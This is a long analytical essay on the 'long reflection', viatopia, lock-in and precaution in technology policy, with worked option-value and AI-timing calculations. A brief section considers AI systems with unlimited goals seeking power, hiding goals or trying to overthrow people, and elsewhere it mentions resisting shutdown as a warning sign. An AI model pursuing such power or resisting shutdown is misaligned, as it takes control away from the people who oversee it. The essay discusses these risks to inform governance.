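In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should proceed in three phases. It would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. During a "long reflection", people would then work out what they ultimately want. They would set about achieving humanity's potential only after that. Ord wanted people to be sufficiently confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking any step that might fix much of the future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms.

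Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. A research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which MichaelA (2020) reproduces in *Quotes about the long reflection*, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once mentioned a million. If the Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years, 10,000 years is only one part in 50,000 of that time. But even a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year would compound to about 63% over those 10,000 years, so the plan makes sense only if humanity becomes safe first.

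Ord guessed that the "bare minimum" of binding international rules would be enough, so long as they stopped people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He did not call for a world government, which he thought might spread totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that such minimal rules would not stop irreversible change. Much of it comes from many people making similar small choices, which within a few decades can transform a society so deeply that going back would be enormously expensive. Cities came to depend on cars without anyone making a bold decision, for example, but a country that wanted to do without cars would now have to rebuild its cities. Preventing this sort of change for centuries would be much harder than preventing a few weapons or pandemics, and Hanson thinks any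 body that could do it would deserve the name "world government".

He also doubted that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static world of debate about values would come to think such a world proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to move on. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), had already asked why people who could manage 10,000 years of collective philosophy would want to stop. The result might be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom classes as an existential catastrophe.

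In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the post, one defender suggested a narrower rule, under which society could make many changes that were very hard to reverse, provided it kept seeking the truth and banned changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. A reply, evidently from Hanson himself, said that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if any cost is acceptable, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. This is a serious problem for the middle position, because banning only strictly irreversible changes would permit a dictatorship that a revolution might one day overthrow, while banning everything expensive to reverse would rule out most of the changes in economic history. Someone has to decide how costly a change must be to reverse before it counts as closing off choice.

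Other defenders argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than an unregulated economy of uploads like the one Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. Hanson evidently disagreed about the uploads, saying that their world would contain much that he values. Better evidence about whether states can coordinate would not settle that disagreement.

Halting material change might also damage the reflection itself. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. If Hanson and Hopster are right that people's values respond to their living conditions, a society that froze those conditions would lose one source of new moral ideas.

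Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that an economy growing 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. A 200-year period of reflection would therefore have to block even modest growth for people to finish thinking before the world changed radically. If it allowed growth, it would look much like the debate free societies already have. Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the reflection to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. People would then have to either obey conclusions they found alien or treat the AI as one more voice in the debate, in which case it might persuade hardly anyone.

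### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes this as a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill thinks a society can likewise prepare for an excellent future without knowing what it would look like.

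*Why Viatopia is Important* quotes his earlier description of such a society. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. The 2026 essay adds things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, and the ability to avoid war and to trade.

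He prefers this to aiming at a particular utopia because earlier generations were confident about theirs and, he thinks, obviously wrong. He expects our descendants to find our utopias just as repellent. This is Hanson's parity argument, but MacAskill uses it to support a plan. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", because superintelligence would bring many large problems at once and the approach offers no way to rank them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill said that someone aiming for viatopia might accept slower progress against disease and poverty to avoid locking in a terrible future.

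In a comment on the annotated version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. They probably are better at some of it, since almost everyone can agree on avoiding war, but that part of the plan gives the least guidance. MacAskill also wants better arguments to win out over time, and Wei Dai objected in another comment that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

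A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Goldstein and Salib test this definition with an invented case. A small group with good morals could try to seize power permanently, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. A liberal society would certainly reach 45%. The coup is worth 10% on average, counting failure as zero, but it alone offers any chance of crossing the threshold. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which option viatopia's supporters should choose. The sensible answer is to use the threshold to describe a good position and to compare actions by their expected results, which here favour the liberal society.

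### Commitments that expire

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes short commitments that people could renew if they needed more time, because he does not think governments could agree today to a pause lasting centuries. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month, which it could perhaps do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders, with help from better AI advisers than exist now, could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several.

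Once AI reached human level and was safely under control, the leading country could also invite every other country to a constitutional convention. Delegates would have a month to decide how to govern the world afterwards, including who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution that lasted a year. MacAskill hopes that a short period of reflection would lead to a longer one, just as a ruler's temporary power can become permanent.

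The two processes differ, a commenter on the post observed, because a ruler who wants power has the same motive to extend his rule each time, whereas delegates may change their minds and decide they have reflected enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists among humanity's flaws that people do not realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Leaders with this flaw might finish a one-month pause feeling sure they needed no more time. The commenter also noted that a constitution lasting a month, then a year, then longer could itself become a gradual lock-in. Another commenter expected opponents to resist even a short pause if its supporters openly hoped to extend it.

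It is also unclear who should hold power in the meantime. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but expects that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe. In his view, that group should stop anyone from destroying the world with AI, then hand the larger questions to a process that allows moral growth. He would keep the period of reflection short if that were enough. He trusts that people who could solve such a hard technical problem would also be willing to give up control.

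MacAskill would rather distribute power widely from the start. He told 80,000 Hours that any single actor would probably have mistaken moral views even after reflection, and that people who win supreme power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tend to be worse than people chosen at random. Soares's researchers might be much better people than those dictators, but technical skill is weak evidence that someone would give up power.

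### The lock-in paradox

The essay on viatopia also calls for a society stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. This raises what MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent the lock-in of values. The book recommends a "morally exploratory world", in which different societies try different ways of living and the best ones prevail through people's free choices. Such a world would not last if one society could conquer the others.

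Any rule strong enough to stop lock-in will take some choice away from later people. Suppose a constitution forbids anyone to rule for more than ten years. If an ordinary majority can repeal the limit, a popular ruler can have it removed and stay for life. If nobody can ever repeal it, later people must keep it even if they live for a thousand years and find ten-year terms absurdly short.

But some rules restrict later choices much less than others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill praised the American Constitutional Convention, where about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. He described this as partly "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself", and contrasted it with giving absolute power to one family. The example also shows how hard it is to keep such a method neutral. The same delegates barred Congress from banning the import of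 slaves before 1808, and made that clause unamendable until then.

### How few rules might be enough

MacAskill compares viatopia to the "meta-utopia" that Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a framework in which many communities pursue their own ideals. No community may impose its ideal on others, and anyone may leave. Monks and libertines could both live as they liked without anyone having to settle which of them was right.

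Those two rules are a good starting point for the smallest set of institutions worth locking in, but technology that lets people alter minds would make them harder to apply. The right to leave already does little for people who don't know of anywhere else to go. MacAskill expects that some people may one day alter their own minds so that they never consider other views. A community could do the same to its children, who would then never want to leave even though they had the right to. The framework would probably need a rule against removing another person's ability to reconsider, which many parents would see as interference with how they raise their children.

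A community could also leave its neighbours alone while claiming everything that nobody yet owned. MacAskill worries that whoever first seizes resources in space will keep them indefinitely, so his smallest set might include a rule for sharing them out. Goldstein and Salib argue instead that trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, whoever owned them first, and that democracies can break up firms that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. This is reassuring only if a government stays stronger than the largest owner, and it might not if that owner has an army or can move to another star.

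The framework would need courts to settle disputes, some way to enforce their decisions, and a procedure for amending the rules. Forethought's nightwatchman machines are one extreme proposal for enforcement. Goldstein and Salib think liberal democracies already have most of what is needed, because elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all stop one institution from dominating the rest.

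They admit that AI would break some of these arrangements. If every AI system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and win every election. They suggest denying votes to systems that only do what their owners want, or capping the share of votes that AI systems hold. A constitution written before AI existed might easily have made "one agent, one vote" permanent to prevent domination, and the rule would then have led to domination once AI systems could vote. It therefore seems safer to entrench a few protections and a demanding way to amend them than to entrench the details of how people vote.

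### A narrow target that nobody should choose yet

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a future of great abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, and that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. The essay belongs to Forethought's Better Futures series, which also recommends viatopia, an approach in which society does not yet choose a particular future to aim for. The two ideas seem to conflict, because a society that has not chosen what to aim for is unlikely to reach one of the few futures that would achieve most of that value.

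Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two philosophers, replies that people can reach a narrow target if they eventually aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. Society could put off choosing a destination, as long as enough people later worked out where to go and still had the means to get there.

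This could happen through convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the right moral view and act on it. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With far greater technology, someone who valued only pleasure and someone who valued only satisfied preferences would want very different lives. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

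Past moral progress is only limited reassurance, because many victims of injustice won their rights by protesting. Chickens cannot protest, and engineers might design digital workers never to want to. The argument also doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. Such truths may be so strange that people refuse to act on them, and if there are none, different people may not reach the same conclusions on reflection.

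Forethought puts more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, so nobody would have to decide which was right. Even a small minority with the correct view could secure most of what mattered, as long as others cared about different things.

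Trade works much less well between groups that both want as much as possible of incompatible things. If two equal groups divide the universe, each gets half of what it wants, and a shared way of life is better for both only if each thinks it more than half as good as its own ideal. If a thousand equal groups each want to fill the universe with a different kind of happiness and think the other kinds worthless, each gets a thousandth of what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such preferences to become more common as people grow richer and satisfy their ordinary wants.

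MacAskill's greatest worry about compromise is extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless those who do care pay him. If resources spent on cruelty did 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good when well spent, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel the good that the other 99% could do. Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion. A majority might also ban what a minority most valued, and if only a few people ruled, there might be nobody among them who held the correct view and could bargain for it.

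The reconciliation therefore moves the difficult choice to the rules for bargaining. Forethought acknowledges that the result would depend on who held power, when the bargaining took place, and what would happen if it failed. Whoever designs those rules will favour some futures over others, even if they try not to. Competition could also decide the outcome before any bargaining began. Preventing that might take taxes or limits on growth like those Bostrom proposed, which go well beyond a ban on irreversible steps.

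In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% in light of some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis. These are personal judgements, but they suggest he thinks present society is far from the 50% that would make it a viatopia.

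Carlsmith noticed that a narrow target also seems to give people a reason to seize power. Forethought answers with an example. Suppose people's values never converge and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to you if you controlled everything. Multiplying your power by a hundred might raise that to a millionth. If values do converge, with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the maximum, you would gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to raising that chance could raise it by more. The reply is weakest for a president or the head of a leading AI company, who might be able to multiply their power far more than a hundredfold.

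### AI systems with limited goals

Some opponents of lock-in would give AI systems only goals that are limited in scope. Many safety researchers instead want AI systems to share their operators' goals, but this could help one group impose its ideal on everyone. A system whose goal is to cure cancer has little use for more resources once it has succeeded, whereas one whose goal is to maximise profit or happiness can always use more. If no powerful system had an unlimited goal, none would gain much by taking over the world, and values could keep changing without anyone having to choose the best ones.

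It is hard to tell which goals are limited. One system could write a plan for maximising a company's profits and another could carry it out, so that together they pursued an unlimited goal although each had only a single task to finish. A goal of earning exactly 10^100 dollars has an end point but would still require more than the whole economy. A system with an unlimited goal may also defeat competitors with limited goals. The restriction would therefore protect the world only if almost every developer obeyed it, or if the limited systems could stop the others.

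A stricter version would give AI no aims beyond following instructions. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that there is an important argument for this, since such a system would have no reason to seek power, and any sign of a hidden goal would be a clear warning. But AI systems learn from text by people who have goals, so they may pick up a goal anyway. Training a system to obey any order might also give it other traits of people who obey any order, whom he compares to psychopaths.

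He would instead give AI broad and uncontroversial aims, such as keeping power widely distributed and letting people reflect. He would also make it risk-averse, so that it preferred a guaranteed share of what it wanted to a small chance of getting everything. Even if its goals turned out to be wrong, it would then have more reason to make a deal with people than to try to overthrow them. He says only evidence can show whether systems that simply follow instructions are safer.

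## Whether unpredictability favours restriction or freedom

Ord and MacAskill would leave the largest choices to later people, who should know more than we do. Governments still have to decide what to permit before that knowledge is available. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that ignorance of the future was a reason for restraint, while the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper thought it was a reason for freedom. Economists have since worked out when a government would do best to wait and learn before committing.

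### Jonas and the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), Jonas argued that technology had outgrown traditional ethics. The old rules depended on people being able to roughly foresee the effects of their actions, because most actions affected only those nearby and resembled earlier ones. Technology can now change the whole planet, and according to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas held that the past offers hardly any basis for predicting such results.

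Jonas says we should give a forecast of disaster more weight than an equally uncertain forecast of happiness when our power exceeds our foresight to this extent. Technology advances in large steps that leave little time to correct errors, unlike evolution, whose small steps allow for many mistakes. A new technology also gains momentum, so people choose the first step freely but have less choice about later ones. Fear is useful because we often discover what we value only when we imagine losing it. Jonas calls its deliberate use a "heuristics of fear".

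Hans Jonas absolutely prohibits gambling with the existence or the "essence of man as a whole", however great the possible gain. He would allow a desperate gamble to escape an equally great disaster, but not to improve a tolerable life. Because the rule protects humanity's essence as well as its existence, it could also forbid a technology that left people alive but no longer capable of responsibility.

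Many scholars trace the precautionary principle to Jonas, and *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) examines that connection. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration is much weaker than Jonas's rule. It says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective protection.

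Jonas's rule is hard to apply because someone can forecast disaster from almost any policy, including a restriction. Jonas himself suggested that tyranny might be necessary to halt an ecological crisis, and critics accused him of authoritarianism. But a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would also put humanity's essence at stake, so his rule would seem to forbid both allowing the crisis and imposing such a tyranny to stop it. The rule gives clear guidance only when one option is much more dangerous than the others, and knowing that takes some foresight.

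### Hayek and Popper on ignorance

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek based the case for freedom mainly on ignorance. If people knew everything that affected their present and future wishes, he wrote, there would be little case for liberty. Since nobody knows this, society does better to let many people try different things and copy what works. The loss from a restriction is mostly invisible, because nobody can list the inventions a ban prevents, even if an official can estimate how many accidents it prevents. Hayek concluded that governments would almost always decide against freedom if they judged each restriction only by its foreseeable effects, so they should treat freedom as a general principle.

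Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny* gives two examples of effects of electricity that no regulator could have weighed in advance. Many American houses once had dark red or green walls, partly to hide soot from kerosene lamps, and electric light made white walls practical. Electric motors let factories place machines anywhere instead of close to a steam engine. This helped make the assembly line possible, which reduced the skill that factory jobs required. The essay says that humanity "has no helmsman" and that the state should act as an umpire between people with different ambitions.

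Unforeseen effects can also be bad. In *Towards innovation democracy*, Stirling (2014) lists asbestos, thalidomide, lead in petrol and CFCs among innovations that people recognised as harmful only after long delays. He warns against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Hayek's argument is consistent with these cases, because people eventually gave up most such uses, but it depends on people surviving their mistakes and being able to reverse them.

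Hayek accepted general rules, including prohibitions, that apply to everyone and that people know in advance. He objected mainly to officials directing people towards particular results. He could have accepted a law against keeping certain germs outside secure laboratories, but an agency that decided, project by project, which kinds of society inventors were allowed to bring about would be much closer to what he feared.

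Popper's argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is more formal:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because to predict a discovery fully would be to make it now.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second step with the wheel. Anyone who predicted its invention in detail would have had to describe a wheel, and so would have invented it. Popper thought even a calculating machine could not predict its own future results. If he is right, AI that does research would make history harder to predict, because history would depend more on future discoveries.

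Popper also argued that nobody can successfully plan a society as a whole. If planners change thousands of things at once, they can't tell which change caused which result, and planners with that much power tend to silence the people who could tell them what has gone wrong. He preferred the piecemeal engineering that MacAskill rejects.

This is a good argument against a permanent worldwide ban, which would be an experiment on all of humanity with nothing to compare it to. It also counts against releasing a powerful technology everywhere at once, for the same reason. Popper's argument rules out predicting the course of history, but it allows warnings about what would follow if someone took a particular step. An engineer, for example, can know that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without knowing who will build it.

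### What waiting is worth

Hayek and Popper both relied on trial and error, which works badly when an error is permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversibility gives people a reason to wait. Someone who develops a wilderness cannot restore it after learning that it was worth more untouched, but someone who leaves it alone can still develop it later. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra benefit, called the option value of waiting, which a simple comparison of average gains and losses leaves out. This benefit exists even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

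Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of yielding a gain of 10 and a 0.2 probability of causing an irreversible loss of 20. A government can allow it now, ban it permanently, or spend 1 on waiting until it knows whether the technology is safe, and allow it only if it is. The second row of the table widens the spread between the good and bad outcomes without changing their average.

| Possible outcomes | Go ahead now | Ban permanently | Wait until the truth is known |
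|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
| +15 or −40 | 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 15 − 1 = 11 |

A wider spread of outcomes does not change the expected value of going ahead, because the larger possible gain exactly offsets the larger possible loss. It makes waiting more valuable if the government can learn in the meantime which outcome to expect, because the government can then take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. On expected value, a wider spread therefore favours waiting to learn more, but not a permanent ban.

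With the outcomes in the first row, waiting is the best of the three options at any probability of harm between 0.05 and 0.9, not only at 0.2. Below that range, harm is too unlikely to justify checking for it. Above it, the ban is best because the technology is too unlikely to be safe for checking to be worthwhile.

But waiting may teach nothing, and a moratorium may become permanent. Let q be the probability that the government learns the truth, and s the probability that the moratorium never ends. If the moratorium does end, the government gets 8 on average if it has learned the truth. If it has not, it goes ahead anyway and gets 4. So in the first case:

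Value of waiting = (1 − s) × (4 + 4q) − 1

If the moratorium is certain to end (s = 0), waiting is worth 3 + 4q, which is less than the 4 from going ahead now if q is below 0.25. If learning is certain (q = 1), waiting is worth 7 − 8s and loses if s is above 0.375. The two problems make each other worse, so if the moratorium has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, waiting wins only if the chance of learning is above about 56%. With the wider spread, waiting can tolerate a lower chance of learning or a higher chance of permanence. The limits become 0.125 for q when s = 0 and about 0.58 for s when q = 1.

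*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning that not every delay is a real option. To count as one, a delay must leave the person who waits with a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses from waiting, and a genuine decision to make at the end. A moratorium without a research programme or a review date would have trouble meeting these conditions.

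### Giving extra weight to ruin

Expected value treats a loss of 20 as twice as bad as a gain of 10 is good. Someone who agrees with Jonas may think that the end of civilisation deserves more weight. If w is the weight on the loss, going ahead in the first case is worth 8 − 4w. At a weight of 2 it is no better than a ban, and at any higher weight it is worse. Waiting until the truth is known is still worth 7, because the government never suffers the loss.

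With the higher weight, the government should also no longer go ahead if it learns nothing. Waiting would then be worth 8q − 1, assuming that the moratorium ends whenever the technology proves safe. This is better than a ban as long as q, the chance of learning, is above one in eight.

A permanent ban becomes more attractive when tests make mistakes. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous technology one time in twenty. The chance of ruin after waiting is 1%, and waiting is worth 7 − 0.2w, which is better than a ban if the weight w is below 35. Because no test is perfect, someone who gave ruin infinite weight would choose the ban. But a ban carries some risk of ruin too. It might prevent the invention of a defence against a pandemic, or require a police force that became a permanent tyranny. Infinite weight would then rule out every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this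 complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle.

A more moderate argument for giving ruin extra weight is that it also destroys every later opportunity. If a society gambled on five technologies in turn, each with a 20% chance of ruin, its overall chance of ruin would be about 67%, although each gamble looked favourable by itself. This argument can be consistent with using expected value, because the figure of 20 for the loss may simply be too small if it leaves out the gains that a ruined society would never get.

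### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can also let a technology into some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, it harms the sectors that use it in proportion to its capability, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A planner who wants the best result for society should adopt the technology in a sector once:

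Gain this year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss from the disaster

In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and that half the sectors using the technology at that point cannot stop using it. By their formula for updating beliefs, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

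The safest sectors should adopt first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the model implies that about 3% of sectors should be using the new one after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40, with full adoption slightly later.

Faster growth in the technology eventually favours slower adoption in the model if the potential harm is large. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, only about 30% of sectors should be using it after 40 years, and full adoption takes almost 60. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them. If the harm in a sector would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

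In this model, private firms adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax could charge them for the rest. Alternatively, a government could create what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which firms in low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt and those in high-risk sectors have to wait until a set date. This restriction would be partial and temporary.

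### When waiting teaches little

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators instead learn about harms only from real use, a delay also postpones the learning. Faster adoption may then be better because it exposes problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. In the worked example, a moratorium during which regulators learned nothing would be worth 3, compared with 4 for going ahead.

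Society might learn as much from a small trial as from general use, at a lower risk. Suppose that a trial costs 1 and shows whether the technology is dangerous, but exposes a tenth of society to the harm while it runs. If the technology is dangerous, society loses 2 instead of 20, so the trial is worth 8 − 0.4 − 1, or 6.6. If nobody can contain the trial, society could lose the full 20, and the trial is worth only 3. A trial of a medicine fits the first case. A trial of a self-improving AI might fit the second, so testing whether the AI is dangerous could itself cause the disaster.

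*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far firms may advance that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Moving slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later. This approach can work without the regulator knowing exactly how firms learn, which is a considerable advantage over a fixed date, but somebody must still be able to recognise bad news and act on it.

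Gans has also found that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is a good reason to prefer liability for ordinary harms, since courts act after learning what happened. Liability does not help with a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or nobody able to pay.

Regulators may not know how much they will learn from a pause until they are in the middle of it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk from AI and to delay no advance by more than a year. Without safety research, the most capable system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, using all of a laboratory's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with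 the maximum delay of a year, there would be at most 30 months available. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

Those figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. But Gan's general point holds for any moratorium. A government may have to accept either an open-ended delay or the danger that remains after a short one.

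### The costs of delay

In the worked example, the loss from waiting is set at 1. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to estimate how much people already alive would lose by waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and he thinks a well-controlled superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

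His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching superintelligence now raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. That is only the break-even point, and few people would exchange 40 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400, although the gamble averages 42 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

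The choice changes if safety research can make a later launch less dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile while the risk of catastrophe falls quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom derives the best launch time as:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe and r is the rate at which it declines. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

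Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best under the formula, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it removes 50% a year, the best delay is about four years and the risk falls to 3%. The best delay is therefore longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

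Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once there is a finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. When he adds tests that the system can pass or fail, the best plan has no fixed release date. Developers release the system earlier if the tests go well and later if they go badly, which is another example of option value. In his calculations, a dislike of gambling with one's life makes the best delays longer, but not dramatically.

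He lists many ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A brief moratorium might also become permanent without anyone intending it, an outcome he calls a "permaban". Officials could keep postponing a launch, thinking each time that tomorrow would be better, just as a swimmer who dreads cold water keeps deciding to go in a minute later.

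The calculations leave out people who do not exist yet, and counting them can justify much longer delays. If civilisation could last another 500 million equally valuable years, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one part in five million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's narrower standpoint all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

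Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. It does show that a moratorium has victims, even if nobody can name them. They would tend to be old or ill people, who have the most reason to want an early launch.

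### Excluding what nobody can predict

Waiting is useful only if a government can recognise the futures it wants to rule out. A follower of Popper might object that a government can't know which futures to exclude if it can't predict them. The usual reply is that people can recognise broad classes of failure without a detailed forecast. A homeowner can buy a smoke alarm without knowing where a fire will start, and human extinction would be a disaster whether a germ or a machine caused it.

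*Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, by the philosopher of technology Nordmann, gives some support to this reply. It describes physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it landed on a marked spot. Many let go directly above the spot, although they knew that the ball would keep moving forwards. Knowing what will happen is therefore not enough to prepare someone for it. People can also sometimes prepare without knowing the future in detail. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station without knowing whether or when one will, because they know what crashes and fires are like.

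Covid-19 shows that people can know what kind of disaster to expect and still respond poorly. In *COVID-19 and the Futility of Control in the Modern World*, Stirling and Scoones (2020) point out that experts had warned for decades that a pandemic was inevitable, but the authorities failed to predict even a single parameter of the disease, and governments were badly prepared. Stirling and Scoones conclude that control over a society's future is an illusion, yet they still call for more precaution and more diversity.

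A government that bans a technology to prevent an event faces the further difficulty of knowing whether the technology leads to the event. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as safe refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Everyone in 1930 would have agreed that losing the ozone layer would be a disaster, but a regulator would not have known to ban CFCs, because chemists identified the danger only in 1974.

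Regulators could instead look for warning signs, such as the ability to spread without human help or to resist being switched off. These signs are so broad that many harmless technologies would also show them. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new technologies are disastrous, and that a rule based on these signs covers nine of them along with 99 harmless ones. If each harmless technology brings 10 units of benefit and each disaster does 20 units of harm, permanently banning everything the rule covers prevents 180 units of harm but gives up 990 units of benefit. Holding all 108 back for testing, at a loss of 1 unit each, would prevent the same harm for a total loss of only 108 units if the tests were accurate. A permanent ban on such weak evidence would make sense only if each disaster did more than 110 units of harm. Some disasters would do that much, so the size of the worst outcome matters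 a great deal even when nobody can describe it.

Changes in values are much harder to classify this way. Nordmann argues that a technology that transforms society also changes the people who live in it, so judging their world by our standards is paternalistic. He would still let us consider an imagined society as a proposal for people like ourselves, without claiming to know what its inhabitants ought to want. His argument resembles the parity argument and makes "bad values" a poor category for a ban. A rule that protects people's ability to reconsider, like the one Nozick's framework would probably need, avoids this problem.

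Governments can also prepare without restricting anything yet. Winter and Bullock recommend this sort of approach in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open. A government could train inspectors, develop tests and decide in advance what evidence would justify a halt. It would then have a better chance of learning from a moratorium and of knowing when to end one.

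## Whether a restriction can stay narrow and be undone

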